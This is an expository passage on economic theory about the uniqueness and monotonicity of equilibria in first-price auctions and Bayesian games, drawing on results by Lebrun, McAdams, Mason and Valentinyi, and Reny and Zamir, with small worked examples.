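*Uniqueness of the equilibrium in first-price auctions* (Lebrun, 2006) proves uniqueness for asymmetric bidders with independent private values if their distribution functions are strictly log-concave at the highest of the points where their values start. If one bidder's values start at 0 and another's at 0.2, the condition applies at 0.2. Strict log-concavity means that equal increases in value raise the distribution function by smaller and smaller percentages. The uniform distribution on [0, 1] has this property. Its distribution function doubles between 0.1 and 0.2 but rises by only half between 0.2 and 0.3. When the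 equilibrium is unique, the method that guesses the top bid has only one guess that leads to valid strategies.

Lizzeri and Persico proved uniqueness for two asymmetric bidders in a class of auctions that includes first-price and all-pay formats. Athey notes that their approach extends to more than two bidders only if the bidders are symmetric, and that it requires the same reserve price for everyone.

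Maskin and Riley (2003) describe it as well known that symmetric bidders have only one symmetric equilibrium, but this does not exclude equilibria in which identical bidders behave differently. In *Uniqueness in symmetric first-price auctions with affiliation*, McAdams (2007) rules out any other monotone equilibrium for any number of symmetric, risk-averse bidders with affiliated types and interdependent values. None of these results covers three or more asymmetric bidders with interdependent values, for whom Reny and Zamir proved that an equilibrium exists.

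### Uniqueness from repeated best replies

A more general test applies to many Bayesian games. Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, compare how strongly a player's own type and the rivals' strategies affect the gain from a higher action. They impose two conditions:

- For each unit by which the action is higher, the gain rises with the player's own type at a rate of at least φ₁ > 0, whatever strategies the rivals use.
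- If the rivals switch from one list of monotone strategies to another, the gain changes, per unit of action, by at most φ₂ times the distance between the two lists. With finitely many actions, this distance is the largest difference between corresponding jump points.

The first condition ensures that every best reply is monotone, even when rivals' strategies are not. If φ₂ is less than φ₁, each round of best replies also brings any two lists of strategies closer together, as in Su and Xu's proof. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, which is monotone, and the simple iteration that failed in Athey's trials converges to it from any starting point.

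The technology example passes the test. A firm of type t gains t − 0.9 plus half the probability that the other firm adopts, so φ₁ is 1 and φ₂ is ½. If the gain is instead t − 1.5 plus twice that probability, φ₂ is 2 and there are three equilibria: both firms always adopt, neither ever adopts, or each adopts when its type is above 0.5.

The test requires a model in which types affect payoffs enough, rivals' actions do not affect payoffs too much, and a player's type does not reveal too much about the others' types. Mason and Valentinyi contrast this with global games, in which players see noisy signals of a common state and uniqueness depends on very small differences between players' information. Their own result depends on large differences, and it does not require players to want higher actions when others choose higher actions.

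The paper gives uniqueness conditions for games with payoff jumps, such as auctions, but an ordinary first-price auction with private values fails the first one. Against a rival who always bids 0, bids of 0.1 and 0.2 both win, so the higher bid costs every type an extra 0.1, and its gain does not rise with the type. An auction can fail the test and still have only one equilibrium, as the uniform auction does.

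### Whether every equilibrium is monotone

A search over jump points can find only monotone equilibria. The SCC does not rule out non-monotone ones, because it applies only when the rivals' strategies are monotone. With independent private values and risk-neutral bidders, however, single crossing holds against every strategy, so every equilibrium is monotone, except possibly for types that are indifferent between bids that win equally often, such as bids that never win.

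When types are affiliated, a bidder's beliefs about a rival's type depend on the bidder's own type. If the rival's bids rise and fall as the rival's type increases, the bidder's best bids could in principle do the same. *First price auctions: Monotonicity and uniqueness* (2000) proves that if there are two bidders and each uses a piecewise monotone strategy, equilibrium strategies must be strictly increasing over the range of winning bids, and the equilibrium is effectively unique.

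McAdams's work on asymmetric auctions with affiliation covers more bidders, risk aversion and interdependent values. If a priority order among the bidders breaks ties, every equilibrium, even a mixed one, has the same outcome as some monotone equilibrium. If a fair lottery breaks ties, non-monotone equilibria can exist, but in them bidders tie with positive probability. An economist who finds no ties at the winning bid can therefore consider only monotone equilibria. The lottery also made the best bid fall as the type rose in Reny and Zamir's example with bids of 120 and 167.
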